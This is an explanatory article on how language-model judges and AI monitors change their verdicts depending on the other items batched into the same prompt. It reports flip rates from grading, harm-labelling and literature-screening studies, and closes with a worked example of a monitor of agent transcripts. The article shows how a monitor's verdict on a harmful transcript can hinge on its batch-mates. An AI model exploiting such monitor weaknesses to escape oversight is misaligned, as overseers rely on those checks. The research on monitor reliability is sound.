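# Cross-contamination between items judged together by AI overseers and monitors

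## What does it mean for one item to contaminate the verdict on another?

Language models now do much of the grading, labelling and checking of text, including text from other AI systems. To save money, the people who run them often put many texts into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. The verdict on one text can then depend on which other texts are in the prompt.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example from SciEntsBank, a collection of short science answers with human grades. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer places the optimum within the range. A student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," which a human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters, also graded the answer CORRECT when it was the only one in the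 prompt. When the model graded it in three random batches of 25 answers, it gave PARTIAL in two and CORRECT in the third.

| How the model saw the answer | Verdict | Probability of that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | CORRECT | 0.97 |
| Alone, item labels renamed | CORRECT | 1.00 |
| Batch A, item 14 of 25 | PARTIAL | 1.00 |
| Batch A, item labels renamed | PARTIAL | 1.00 |
| Batch A, instruction reworded | PARTIAL | 1.00 |
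| Batch B, item 15 of 25 | PARTIAL | 0.85 |
| Batch C, item 8 of 25 | CORRECT | 1.00 |

The model was close to certain of its grade almost every time, so this was not a near-tie between two grades that any trivial change might have tipped. New labels or a new wording inside batch A did not change the grade. The three batches differ in the other 24 answers, in their order and in this answer's position among them, so the example does not show which of these differences changed the grade. This is a single answer chosen as an illustration, but on the two harder of Xie and Alanwar's three tasks, their five smallest models changed about one decision in seven from one random batch to another.

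### Judges, monitors and overseers

A *judge* is a language model used to grade, label or compare items. An *item* is one thing to be judged, such as a comment, an answer, a document or the record of an AI agent's work. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the general case as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ takes $n$ candidates and returns a result $R$. Their survey covers both judges that score finished models and judges whose verdicts are used to train new ones.

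A *monitor* is a judge that reads an AI system's transcripts to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. A *transcript* is the record of what an agent read, wrote and did in one run. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model plus a prompt. That monitor reads one transcript, without the agent's internal reasoning, then writes its own reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

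An *overseer* is any judge whose verdicts help to train, check or restrain another AI system. A monitor is an overseer, and so is a judge that scores a model's answers during training. A model that grades schoolwork is a judge but not an overseer, and much of the evidence on contamination comes from judges of this kind.

### Why anyone puts many items in one prompt

*In-context batching* means placing several items in one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. *Single-item grading* means placing one item in each prompt. The reason to batch is to save money. A grading prompt contains a scale, some definitions and often a set of worked examples, and single-item grading resends all of this with every item. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) points out that in prompts with worked examples, the examples take up most of the tokens (the words and word-pieces that models read and write,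 and that vendors bill for). With $b$ items in each prompt, $N$ items need only $N/b$ calls, and each call sends the shared text once.

Vendors also recommend batching. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, suggests it wherever moderation does not have to happen in real time. The sample code wraps each message in a numbered tag and asks for a list of the messages that break the rules. The guide warns that larger batches might slightly lower quality. This warning is about average quality over many messages, and does not address whether the verdict on a particular message depends on what else was in the prompt.

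### How a model writes a list of verdicts

Xie and Alanwar's grading prompt begins with the scale (0 for incorrect, 1 for partially correct, 2 for correct) and a line of context. The 25 answers follow, labelled c0 to c24, and the prompt ends with a request for a JSON object that pairs each label with a digit. The model writes this object from left to right, one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. In these experiments it always chose the most probable token, a rule known as greedy decoding.

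When the model writes the twelfth verdict, its context contains the instructions, all 25 answers (including the thirteen after the twelfth) and the eleven digits it has already written. The label c11 indicates which answer the next digit belongs to, but the model can draw on any earlier token to compute that digit, whichever item the token came from. The architecture doesn't restrict the model to the right item, though training may well teach it to rely mostly on that one.

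The mathematics is easiest to see with two items. Write $x_0$ and $x_1$ for their texts and $y_0$ and $y_1$ for their verdicts. The model produces the pair of verdicts with probability

$$p(y_0, y_1 \mid x_0, x_1) = p(y_0 \mid x_0, x_1)\; p(y_1 \mid x_0, x_1, y_0).$$

A judge that kept the items apart would produce the verdicts with probability $p(y_0 \mid x_0)\,p(y_1 \mid x_1)$. The extra terms in the first formula represent the ways one item can influence another's verdict. Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other texts the *text channel* and the influence of verdicts already written the *verdict channel*. Only the text channel can affect the first verdict in a list, since no verdicts precede it, but all the other texts can influence it because the model reads every answer before grading the first.

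In 2023, Cheng and colleagues suspected something like the verdict channel. They put similar questions in the same batch, hoping that each would help the next, but saw no gain over random grouping. They guessed that errors in earlier answers spread to later ones.

Asking the model to judge each item separately does not prevent contamination through either channel. In the student example, the grade changed even though the prompt included a line stating that each answer stands on its own.

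The same applies to a monitor that receives several transcripts in one prompt, provided it is a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right. The architecture allows one transcript to influence the verdict on another, but the size of that influence has to be measured, and the direct measurements come mostly from short texts and from small or mid-sized models. Agent transcripts can be much longer than those texts. Xie and Alanwar's grading items run to at most 420 characters, including the question and reference answer, while one set of agent transcripts in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* has a median length of about 4,500 tokens.

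### Separability

The property that batching takes for granted has a name, *separability*: the verdict on an item does not depend on its neighbours or on its slot. *Neighbours* are the other items in the prompt, and the *slot* is the item's place in the sequence. To state it exactly, Xie and Alanwar describe the context $c$ of an item by its slot, its membership (which items share the prompt, in whatever order) and the order of the neighbours. Let $Y_i(c)$ be the verdict on item $i$ in context $c$. The judge is separable if

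$$Y_i(c) = Y_i(c') \quad \text{for every item } i \text{ and all contexts } c \text{ and } c'.$$

The property requires the verdict on an item to stay the same when the item is moved or its neighbours are reordered or replaced. The student's answer is an exception, and one exception is enough to show that the property doesn't hold.

Many systems ignore the finer grade and act only on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to remove a comment or pass an answer. The decision is yes when the verdict reaches a threshold, which in the grading task is CORRECT. Decisions can be separable even when verdicts are not. If an answer's verdict changes between INCORRECT and PARTIAL depending on the items judged with it, that violates the definition above, but the decision is no either way.

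The definition also misses shifts that affect every batch equally, because it compares only batches of the same size. A judge that always graded one grade harsher in batches of 25 would count as separable, even though its grades would differ from those it gives the same answers alone. Testing a batched judge therefore requires comparing its grades across batches and also with the grades it gives to single items.

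Separability is closely related to an assumption that many causal inference methods make, called *no interference between units*, under which one person's outcome depends on the treatment that person received and not on what others received. Vaccine trials are the standard example of a violation, since vaccinating one person lowers other people's risk of infection. Separability applies this assumption to the items in a batch and also requires that an item's own slot not affect its verdict. If an experimenter randomly assigns items to batches and slots, then slot, batch membership and order are unrelated to an item's content, and a systematic difference between batches has to come from the context.

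### When influence between items is a fault

A judge can receive items in four formats, and in two of them the items are supposed to affect one another.

| Format | What the judge returns | Should the other items matter? |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt | A verdict on that item | There are none |
| A pair to compare | The better of the two | Yes |
| A list to rank | An order, or the best few | Yes |
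| A batch with a separate verdict for each item | One verdict per item | Not if each verdict should stand alone |

Li and colleagues sort judging tasks by the number of candidates: point-wise for one, pair-wise for two, and list-wise for more. A batch of 25 student answers is therefore list-wise, the same as a list to rank. For contamination, the number of candidates matters less than whether the judge needs the other items to reach a verdict. The judge needs them to decide which answer is best, but not to decide whether a particular answer is correct.

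In a comparison, each item is supposed to influence the verdict on the others. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) credits pair-wise judging with better agreement with humans, because each response gives the judge something to measure the other against. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, recommends list-wise judging where a task calls for a view of the candidates as a whole. Comparisons can still go wrong, since a judge may favour whichever response comes first, or prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The first of these faults is a slot effect, which is unwelcome in every format, whereas a neighbour effect is unwelcome only where the verdict was supposed to concern one item.

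*Contamination* means a failure of separability in that last situation. Whether a case qualifies depends on what the person asking wanted to know, and sometimes on how the items are related. The student's answer is a clear case, because it should be graded against the reference answer and other students' answers are irrelevant. Comments are less clear. Earlier messages in the same conversation help show what a comment means, and a judge that ignored them would do worse, but strangers' comments that happened to arrive in the same minute don't help. The prompt can look identical in both cases. The same distinction applies when an overseer of AI agents judges several transcripts together, since they may come from one joint project or from unrelated jobs.

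### Two other things called batching

Some vendors sell batch services that process many separate prompts, which is different from judging many items in one prompt. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests at once and handles each one independently, at half the normal price and usually within an hour. Each request keeps its own prompt, so a developer who puts one item in each request is still grading items separately. If the developer puts 25 items in each request, the items in a request can again affect one another's verdicts.

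The other namesake arises on the chip. A server that runs a language model groups prompts from different users and processes them together. The prompts stay separate, but the output for one can depend slightly on how many others run alongside it. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The software on the chip picks an order that suits the size of the group. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model was asked 1,000 times for the same short account of the physicist Richard Feynman, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave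 his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding changes which token a model picks only when the top two tokens have almost equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices of a very small model running alone and in a group of 32. Sixty-two choices (0.19%) changed, all of them near-ties. With a coarser number format, 320 changed, about 1%. Rounding has few chances to affect a judge that writes one digit per item, but many more if the judge reasons at length first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models a tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

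### The measures

The *flip rate* is the share of items whose yes-or-no decision differs between two ways of presenting them, such as alone and in a batch. The *flag rate* is the share of items that the judge marks as positive, for example as harmful. Decisions can flip without changing the flag rate. If a judge flags 40 of 100 comments when it reads them one at a time, but in batches clears ten of those and flags ten others, the flag rate is 40% both times and the flip rate is 20%.

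Unlike those two measures, *AUROC* needs correct labels. It is the chance that a judge scores a random positive item above a random negative one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two harmful comments score 3 and 2 and two harmless ones score 2 and 1, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so the AUROC is 0.875.

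If an item gets a yes in a share $p$ of all random batches, two such batches disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.8$ that is 32%. The probability is zero only when the item always gets the same decision, so a judge free of rounding noise has an expected flip rate of zero between random batches exactly when its decisions are separable. Real judges have rounding noise, and trivial changes to a prompt also flip some decisions. Xie and Alanwar therefore also counted the flips after renaming the labels, after rewording the instruction, and after running the same prompts one at a time on the chip. Running the prompts one at a time changed 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on their two harder tasks. They count only the excess over the largest of these three flip rates as an effect of the batch.

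## How often does a verdict change when only the surrounding items change?

In the most direct measurement so far, by Xie and Alanwar, small judges changed on average about one decision in seven when only the surrounding items changed, and mid-sized judges changed about one in ten. Those results are for short texts that leave room for disagreement. On an easier task, the small judges changed only about one decision in thirty.

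### The experiment

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, the judge rates social-media comments from 0 (safe) to 4 (dangerous), and the decision is whether the rating is at least 2, the level for insults and harassment aimed at a person. In the grading task, the judge marks the short science answers described earlier, and the decision is whether an answer is fully correct. In the star task, the judge reads a Yelp review and predicts how many stars the customer gave, and the decision is whether the prediction is at least four.

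For each task, they shuffled the 2,000 items three times independently and cut each sequence into 80 batches of 25. They also gave the judge every item alone. Between any two shuffles, an item's scale, instruction and batch size stay the same, while its neighbours, their order and its own slot differ. In about three-quarters of cases, the item's two batches have no neighbour in common. The flip rate between two shuffles therefore measures the combined effect of everything around the item, and most of that effect came from order and slot.

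The main judges were five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, later repeated the harm and grading tasks. Every model wrote its digits without reasoning first.

### What would have changed anyway

A flip rate means little without a baseline. Suppose a judge changes 13% of its decisions when the same items appear in a different batch. If it also changes 12% when someone renames only the labels, the surrounding items had little effect and the judge is unstable.

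Xie and Alanwar measured their three baselines on one of the shuffles, with every item left in place. On harm and grading, renaming the labels changed 1.6 to 6.0% of decisions and rewording the instruction changed 4.2 to 8.4%. Running the prompts one at a time, which isolates rounding noise, had the smallest effect.

*ChainCheck* (2026) gives a second estimate of rounding noise, from a judge built on Gemma-4-31B. The scoring software sorted texts by length and processed them in groups, so adding new texts regrouped the old ones. The outcome changed in 17 of 2,214 pairs of texts (0.77%), and in all 17 the two scores were almost equal. However, one text's score moved by 0.992, so rounding occasionally shifts a score by more than the gap between two nearly equal scores.

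The effect of wording varies far more from judge to judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that a longer version of the judge's prompt changed 2.0% of verdicts for GPT-5.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, 7.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A baseline measured on one model therefore can't be used for another.

The baseline also has to come from batched prompts. For all five main models, on both harm and grading, renaming the labels changed more decisions when items were batched than when each was judged alone. For Granite on grading, it changed 1.6% of decisions alone and 6.0% in batches. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a related result. In seven of eight settings, repeated calls agreed with each other less when the judge applied several criteria to a text in one call than when each criterion had its own call.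 Some of the difference between single-item and batched grading may therefore be extra instability that any small change would expose. Xie and Alanwar avoid this problem by comparing batches with batches.

### How many decisions changed

The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed between two random shuffles ("new batch") and under whichever of the three trivial changes had the largest effect ("baseline").

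| Model | Harm: new batch | Harm: baseline | Grading: new batch | Grading: baseline | Stars: new batch | Stars: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
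| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 | not run | not run |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 | not run | not run |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 4.3 | not run | not run |

On harm and grading, a new batch changed 11 to 22% of the small models' decisions, which is 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the largest baseline. It changed 6 to 15% of the larger models' decisions, which is 4.2 to 9.1 points more than the largest baseline. When Xie and Alanwar repeated the comparison with the reworded instruction, a new batch still changed 6.1 to 21.0% of decisions across the nine models. AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank items against human labels, barely changed for the small models.

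Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar set a test of whether the effect extends beyond harm, the task they started from. On both grading and stars, at least three of the five small models had to exceed the baseline by a margin whose 95% confidence interval began at 2 points or higher. All five passed on grading but none did on stars, so they claim generality only for judgements with real ambiguity. On stars, a new batch still exceeded the baseline by 1.4 to 2.0 points, and every interval lay above zero.

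The low flip rates for star ratings also depend on the threshold. The predicted rating changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, but about four in five of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as from four stars to five. If the decision had been whether a review earns five stars, the flip rate would have been 5.5 to 6.8%. A flip rate therefore depends on the particular decision and is not a fixed property of a judge or a task.

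### A few coin tosses or many slightly unstable items?

The same flip rate can arise in very different ways. Qwen3-4B's flip rate on harm averaged 13.1% over all three pairs of shuffles. That would happen if 26% of the comments had a 50% chance of either verdict in each batch, so that two batches disagreed on them half the time, and the judge always decided the rest the same way. It would also happen if every comment had a 7% chance of an unusual decision in any batch.

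More batches can distinguish these cases. Over six independent batches, about 25% of the comments should receive both a yes and a no under the coin-toss account, and about 35% under the other. Xie and Alanwar's figure for this model is 31%, which falls between the two, so some comments are close to coin tosses and many more change only occasionally. Across the small models and the two harder tasks, 24.5% to 49.9% of items received mixed decisions over six batches. Comparing only two batches reveals fewer than half of the items that the surroundings can affect.

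### Smaller batches

Reducing the batch size helps only a little. Xie and Alanwar split one of the shuffles into batches of 5, 10 and 50 and compared the decisions with those from single-item grading.

| Items per prompt | Decisions that differ from single-item grading |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9–16% |
| 25 | 11–20% |
| 50 | 12–23% |

Most of the difference already appears with four neighbours. These figures aren't directly comparable with the flip rates between shuffles, because going from one item to five adds neighbours and also changes the form of the task, since the judge now has to write a list and keep track of which label belongs to which text. On star ratings, 4.7 to 5.7% of decisions differed between single-item grading and batches of 25. That is more than between two random batches, which suggests that batching itself shifts some verdicts whatever the neighbours are.

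### Does confidence protect a verdict?

Xie and Alanwar's data suggest that batching everything and then regrading only the items the judge is unsure about would miss many of the flips. They called a judge unsure about an item if it gave the yes decision a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 when the item was alone in the prompt. On harm and grading, unsure items flipped 14 to 38% of the time between batches, but items the judge was sure about still flipped 6 to 21% of the time.

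High-confidence items are usually the majority, so they can account for most flips even if they flip less often. For example, if 10% of items are low-confidence and flip 30% of the time, while the rest flip 10% of the time, three-quarters of all flips come from the high-confidence items. The share of low-confidence items ranged from 2.4% to 47.8% across models, so a fixed confidence cut-off would select very different numbers of items for regrading depending on the model.

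Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar effect when the pressure came from a user. They had eleven frontier models commit to an answer, added a scripted line in which the user pushed back, and compared the result with a control that lacked the line. Answers near a model's decision boundary flipped several times as often as others, yet items the model was certain about still accounted for about half of the total effect where the effect was largest. User pushback differs from a neighbouring item, but in both experiments a model's high confidence in one context only weakly predicted what it would do in another.

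The item's own ambiguity seems to matter more. The effect was smallest on the star task, where the judges also agreed best with the true answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open models labelled the same texts ten times each, one text per prompt, with random sampling. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that had divided human coders and on 11% of those that had not. Two of the other six models also changed their labels significantly more often on the texts that had divided the coders. These changes came from random sampling, not from neighbouring items, so they support the link to ambiguity only indirectly.

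### Does a larger model solve the problem?

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were clearly less affected by trivial changes. In an earlier run on 2,000 random comments, renaming the label of a single item changed 24.2% of decisions for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 3.2% for the 4-billion model and 1.1% for the 8-billion model. Batching changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8% of decisions, respectively. The smallest model was so unstable that its batch effect can't be distinguished from noise. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, the noise fell by two-thirds but the batch effect barely changed.

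Larger models did not consistently have lower flip rates. On the main harm sample, grading in batches of 25 differed from single-item grading on 14.0% of decisions for Qwen3-8B, 12.0% for Qwen3-14B and 17.0% for Qwen3-32B. In the Gemma and GLM families, the larger model had lower flip rates on both tasks, but its baseline was lower too. A new batch changed about two to three times as many decisions as the largest baseline for the small models, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as many for the large ones. The larger Gemma and GLM models are therefore steadier in general, but not especially resistant to changes in the surrounding items. Xie and Alanwar decline to claim a trend because they have only one or two large models per family.

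They first noticed the effect in Jev 1.13, a closed commercial model that moderated Chinese video comments in requests of 16. On two public collections of Chinese comments, grading in batches instead of singly changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions, while two runs of identical batches differed on 1.7% and 1.5%. Regrouping the comments by topic changed 6.7% and 8.7%, but this result is weaker than it looks, because rewording the rubric changed nearly as many (5.8% and 7.1%). The model returns a probability for each comment rather than a written list of verdicts, so neighbouring comments can affect a decision only through their text.

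### Screening studies for literature reviews

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) counted flips in a task with longer texts and larger models. The judge reads a study's title and abstract and decides whether the study meets the criteria for a literature review. They ran 6,642 studies from five software engineering reviews through Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini, judging each study both alone and in a batch of 20. They did this both with and without a sentence giving the true share of relevant studies in the review.

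Without that sentence, batching changed an average of 16.0% of Llama's decisions (5.6 to 26.7%, depending on the review) and 5.7% of GPT-5-mini's (1.3 to 14.0%). With the sentence in both prompts, the ranges were similar, at 5.1 to 26.3% for Llama and 1.1 to 11.0% for GPT-5-mini. Hida and colleagues conclude that stating the share does not reliably calibrate the judge.

In the review of code-comment quality, 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant. Batching changed 114 of Llama's decisions, 29 for the better and 85 for the worse. On balance, the batched judge included 16 more relevant studies and 72 more irrelevant ones. Its F2-score still rose from 0.37 to 0.46, because that score combines the share of relevant studies found with the share of included studies that are relevant, and gives more weight to the former. At least 16 of the 71 relevant studies (23%) received a different decision, compared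 with 5.6% of all studies. When positives are rare, as they usually are for a monitor, the overall flip rate can hide a much higher rate among the items that matter most.

The *net shift* is the share of studies whose verdict changes from exclude to include, minus the share whose verdict changes the other way. It shows whether batching made the judge more or less inclusive.

| Subject of the review | Studies | Relevant | Net shift, Llama-3.3-70B (points) | Net shift, GPT-5-mini (points) |
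|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure in software engineering | 1,812 | 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| Quality of code comments | 2,048 | 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Detection of code smells | 1,527 | 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| Certifying machine-learning systems | 955 | 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| Conflicts when merging software models | 300 | 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama became more inclusive in the four reviews with few relevant studies and much stricter in the balanced one, where 78 of the 80 decisions it changed went from include to exclude. Random scatter would not produce such a lopsided count. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may pull each batch towards a middling share of inclusions. The pattern fits, but all the evidence that the model becomes stricter comes from one review of 300 studies, which also differs from the others in subject and criteria. Among the other four, the shift doesn't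 rise or fall steadily with the share of relevant studies.

Hida and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts, so their flip rates lack the baseline that Xie and Alanwar's have. This gap is probably harmless for Llama, because its batched decisions were highly repeatable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) had the same model screen 518 papers five times, one paper per prompt, and it made identical decisions each time. In the batch experiment, the added sentence changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions. This is surprising, since the same sentence changed 0.9 to 2.3% of its single-item decisions. Hida and colleagues think the long prompt may have drawn the model's attention away from the sentence.

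GPT-5-mini's results are harder to interpret. Adding the sentence changed up to 6.3% of its single-item decisions and up to 9.3% of its batched ones, not far below the effect of batching. Hida and colleagues report running it at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, but Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, report that the model accepts only temperature 1. If they are right, part of its flip rate comes from random sampling. In *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled the same section headings in three passes with an agreement of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, which gives a rough idea of that noise. The model's net shift of −11.0 points in the balanced review is harder to attribute to noise, because there is no obvious reason noise would push decisions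 in one direction.

Hida and colleagues also used only one shuffle, and they compared items judged alone with items judged in batches, never one batch with another. Their flip rates therefore include any effect of the batch format itself. Only Xie and Alanwar's comparison isolates the effect of changing the surrounding items.

### Frontier models

No published study appears to report flip rates for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest work uses somewhat older or cheaper models and measures average performance.

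Pipal and colleagues had eight commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, label 3,962 tweets in batches of up to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy in batches of 100 stayed within 2 points of single-item accuracy. They shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so they didn't compare different random batches. They released the raw outputs, so anyone could count how many labels change with batch size.

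Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*. The models screened 790 medical references in batches of 1 to 790, with ten runs at each size and the references always in the same order. The published figures are averages, but they can still give a minimum flip rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant references when it read them singly and 98% in batches of 200, so batching must have changed its decision on at least 13% of them in a typical run. For GPT-5, the share rose from 95% to between 97 and 99%, which gives a minimum of about 2%. The true flip rates could be much higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

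Not all of those changes are contamination. The 93 relevant references came from 53 trials, and the prompt told the model to include further publications from a trial it had already included, so seeing one paper could legitimately help the model judge a later one from the same trial.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) covers GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 on prompts with up to 2,000 items. Rearranging the items hardly changed the overall success rates, but those rates don't show whether the models succeeded on the same items each time.

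### How far these tasks are from monitoring

Even the titles and abstracts in the literature-review experiment are far shorter than a typical agent transcript. Longer items might interfere with each other less, because the judge has more evidence about each one, or they might interfere more, because the judge has more text to keep separate.

Xie and Alanwar's judges also answered immediately, whereas many monitors write out their reasoning before giving a score. Reasoning about one item at a time could help a judge focus on the right text, but it also adds text about earlier items to the context in which the judge assesses later ones. GPT-5-mini reasons before answering and changed fewer decisions than Llama, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning.

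The flip rate also depends on the mix of items. When the small models judged comments one at a time, they put roughly half of them at or above the harm threshold, so the sample contained many comments that could go either way. A monitor that reads mostly routine transcripts would probably have a lower overall flip rate, as the star task suggests, but its borderline cases would include the transcripts on which its verdict matters most.

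## Does it matter if verdicts change but accuracy does not?

Changed verdicts hardly matter when only the total is needed, such as when estimating what share of a million comments is abusive. The total stays the same if wrongly gained and wrongly lost flags balance out. Changes matter much more when a verdict decides what happens to a particular item, such as whether a person reads an agent's transcript. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct label, is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many verdicts are wrong, not on which ones.

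### What batching saves

A researcher who codes 100,000 tweets on four questions needs 400,000 calls with one tweet and one question per prompt, but only 4,000 with 25 tweets and all four questions per prompt. Pipal and colleagues estimate that this cuts the bill for a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

Pipal and colleagues found that putting 100 tweets in each prompt cut token costs by over 80%, and six of their eight models stayed within 2 points of their single-item accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets per prompt. Several models classified tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches. The researchers suggest that seeing many tweets together may help a model distinguish between topics.

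Batching also saves time. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, a workshop paper at the database conference VLDB, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) timed five commercial models on five tasks with 100 documents each. Every call carried a fixed delay, mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, regardless of prompt length. Batching spread that delay over many documents and made processing up to 14 times faster. Batches of eight already gave most of the benefit. Accuracy stayed flat in batches of up to 100 short texts and in batches of up to ten commercial contracts of about 9,800 tokens each. These contracts are longer than many agent transcripts, but the task was to extract clauses, not to judge conduct.

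Results were similar in screening references for medical reviews. Fagerberg and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 99% of the relevant references at every batch size below 790, and 98% when all 790 were in one prompt. In batches of 100, GPT-5 found 97% of the relevant references and correctly excluded 98% of the irrelevant ones.

Very large batches cause failures. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant references in batches of 200 but only 48% in batches of 400. In Pipal and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy at the largest batch sizes. But anyone who checks accuracy will notice a drop like that and choose a smaller batch. There is good evidence that batching at moderate sizes reduces accuracy only slightly on tasks like these.

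Qu and colleagues believe accuracy holds up because modern models can judge each document in a prompt independently. Independent verdicts would keep accuracy flat, but accuracy can also stay flat when verdicts depend heavily on the other documents in the prompt.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose a judge makes a yes-or-no decision on the same items in two formats, A and B, such as alone and in batches. Let $e_A$ be the share of items it gets wrong in format A, $e_B$ the share it gets wrong in format B, and $e_{AB}$ the share it gets wrong in both. If both decisions on an item are right, they agree. If both are wrong they also agree, since there is only one wrong answer. The decisions therefore differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The share of items wrong only in A is $e_A - e_{AB}$, and the share wrong only in B is $e_B - e_{AB}$. Adding these gives the flip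 rate:

$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}.$$

An accuracy test measures $e_A$ and $e_B$ but not $e_{AB}$, which requires comparing the two sets of decisions item by item. If both error rates equal $e$, and $e$ is at most one half, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to $2e$. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash identified positive film reviews with an accuracy of about 0.9 at every batch size. With 100 reviews, up to 20 decisions could therefore differ between two batch sizes. Xie and Alanwar report error rates of 20 to 38% for their small judges on the harm and grading tasks, and calculate that equal accuracy would have been compatible with flip rates of up to 41 to 74%, depending on the model and task.

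With more than two possible labels, a verdict can also change from one wrong label to another, so the formula gives only a minimum.

The formula also shows that few verdicts can change when a judge is nearly always right, both on single items and in batches. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed at most about 1% of the relevant references when it read them one at a time and almost none in batches of 100, so its decisions on those references can have differed in only 1 or 2% of cases.

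Counts of shared errors are rare, but Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) report some in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. They had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 titles and abstracts twice, with the same instructions and the same files of about 100 records. Of the 316 papers that proved eligible on a full reading, the first run missed 55 and the second missed 54. Both runs missed 40 of the same papers, so they disagreed on $55 + 54 - 2 \times 40 = 29$ eligible papers. Across all 1,131 records they disagreed on 94. Because the batches were the same, these disagreements come from ordinary variation between runs, not contamination. They still show that two sets of decisions can have almost the same error rate and differ on about one eligible paper in eleven.

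### A monitor with the same score in both formats

The consequences are more serious when the judge is looking for something rare. A monitor might read 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and miss 20 harmful ones and falsely flag 200 harmless ones whether it reads them singly or in batches. In both formats, its accuracy is 97.8%, it catches 80% of the harmful transcripts and it raises 280 flags. The number of verdicts that differ between the formats depends entirely on how many errors they share.

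| Overlap between the errors in the two formats | Harmful transcripts with different verdicts | Harmless transcripts with different verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-quarters shared | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Unrelated (expected number) | 32 | 392 | 424 |
| None shared | 40 | 400 | 440 |

In the last row, the monitor misses 20 harmful transcripts when it reads them one at a time and a different 20 when it reads them in batches. The outcome for 40 of the 100 harmful transcripts therefore depends on the format, although only 4.4% of all verdicts differ. This row is close to the one for unrelated errors, because two small sets of errors rarely overlap by chance. So the flip rate is low only if the monitor makes mostly the same mistakes in both formats.

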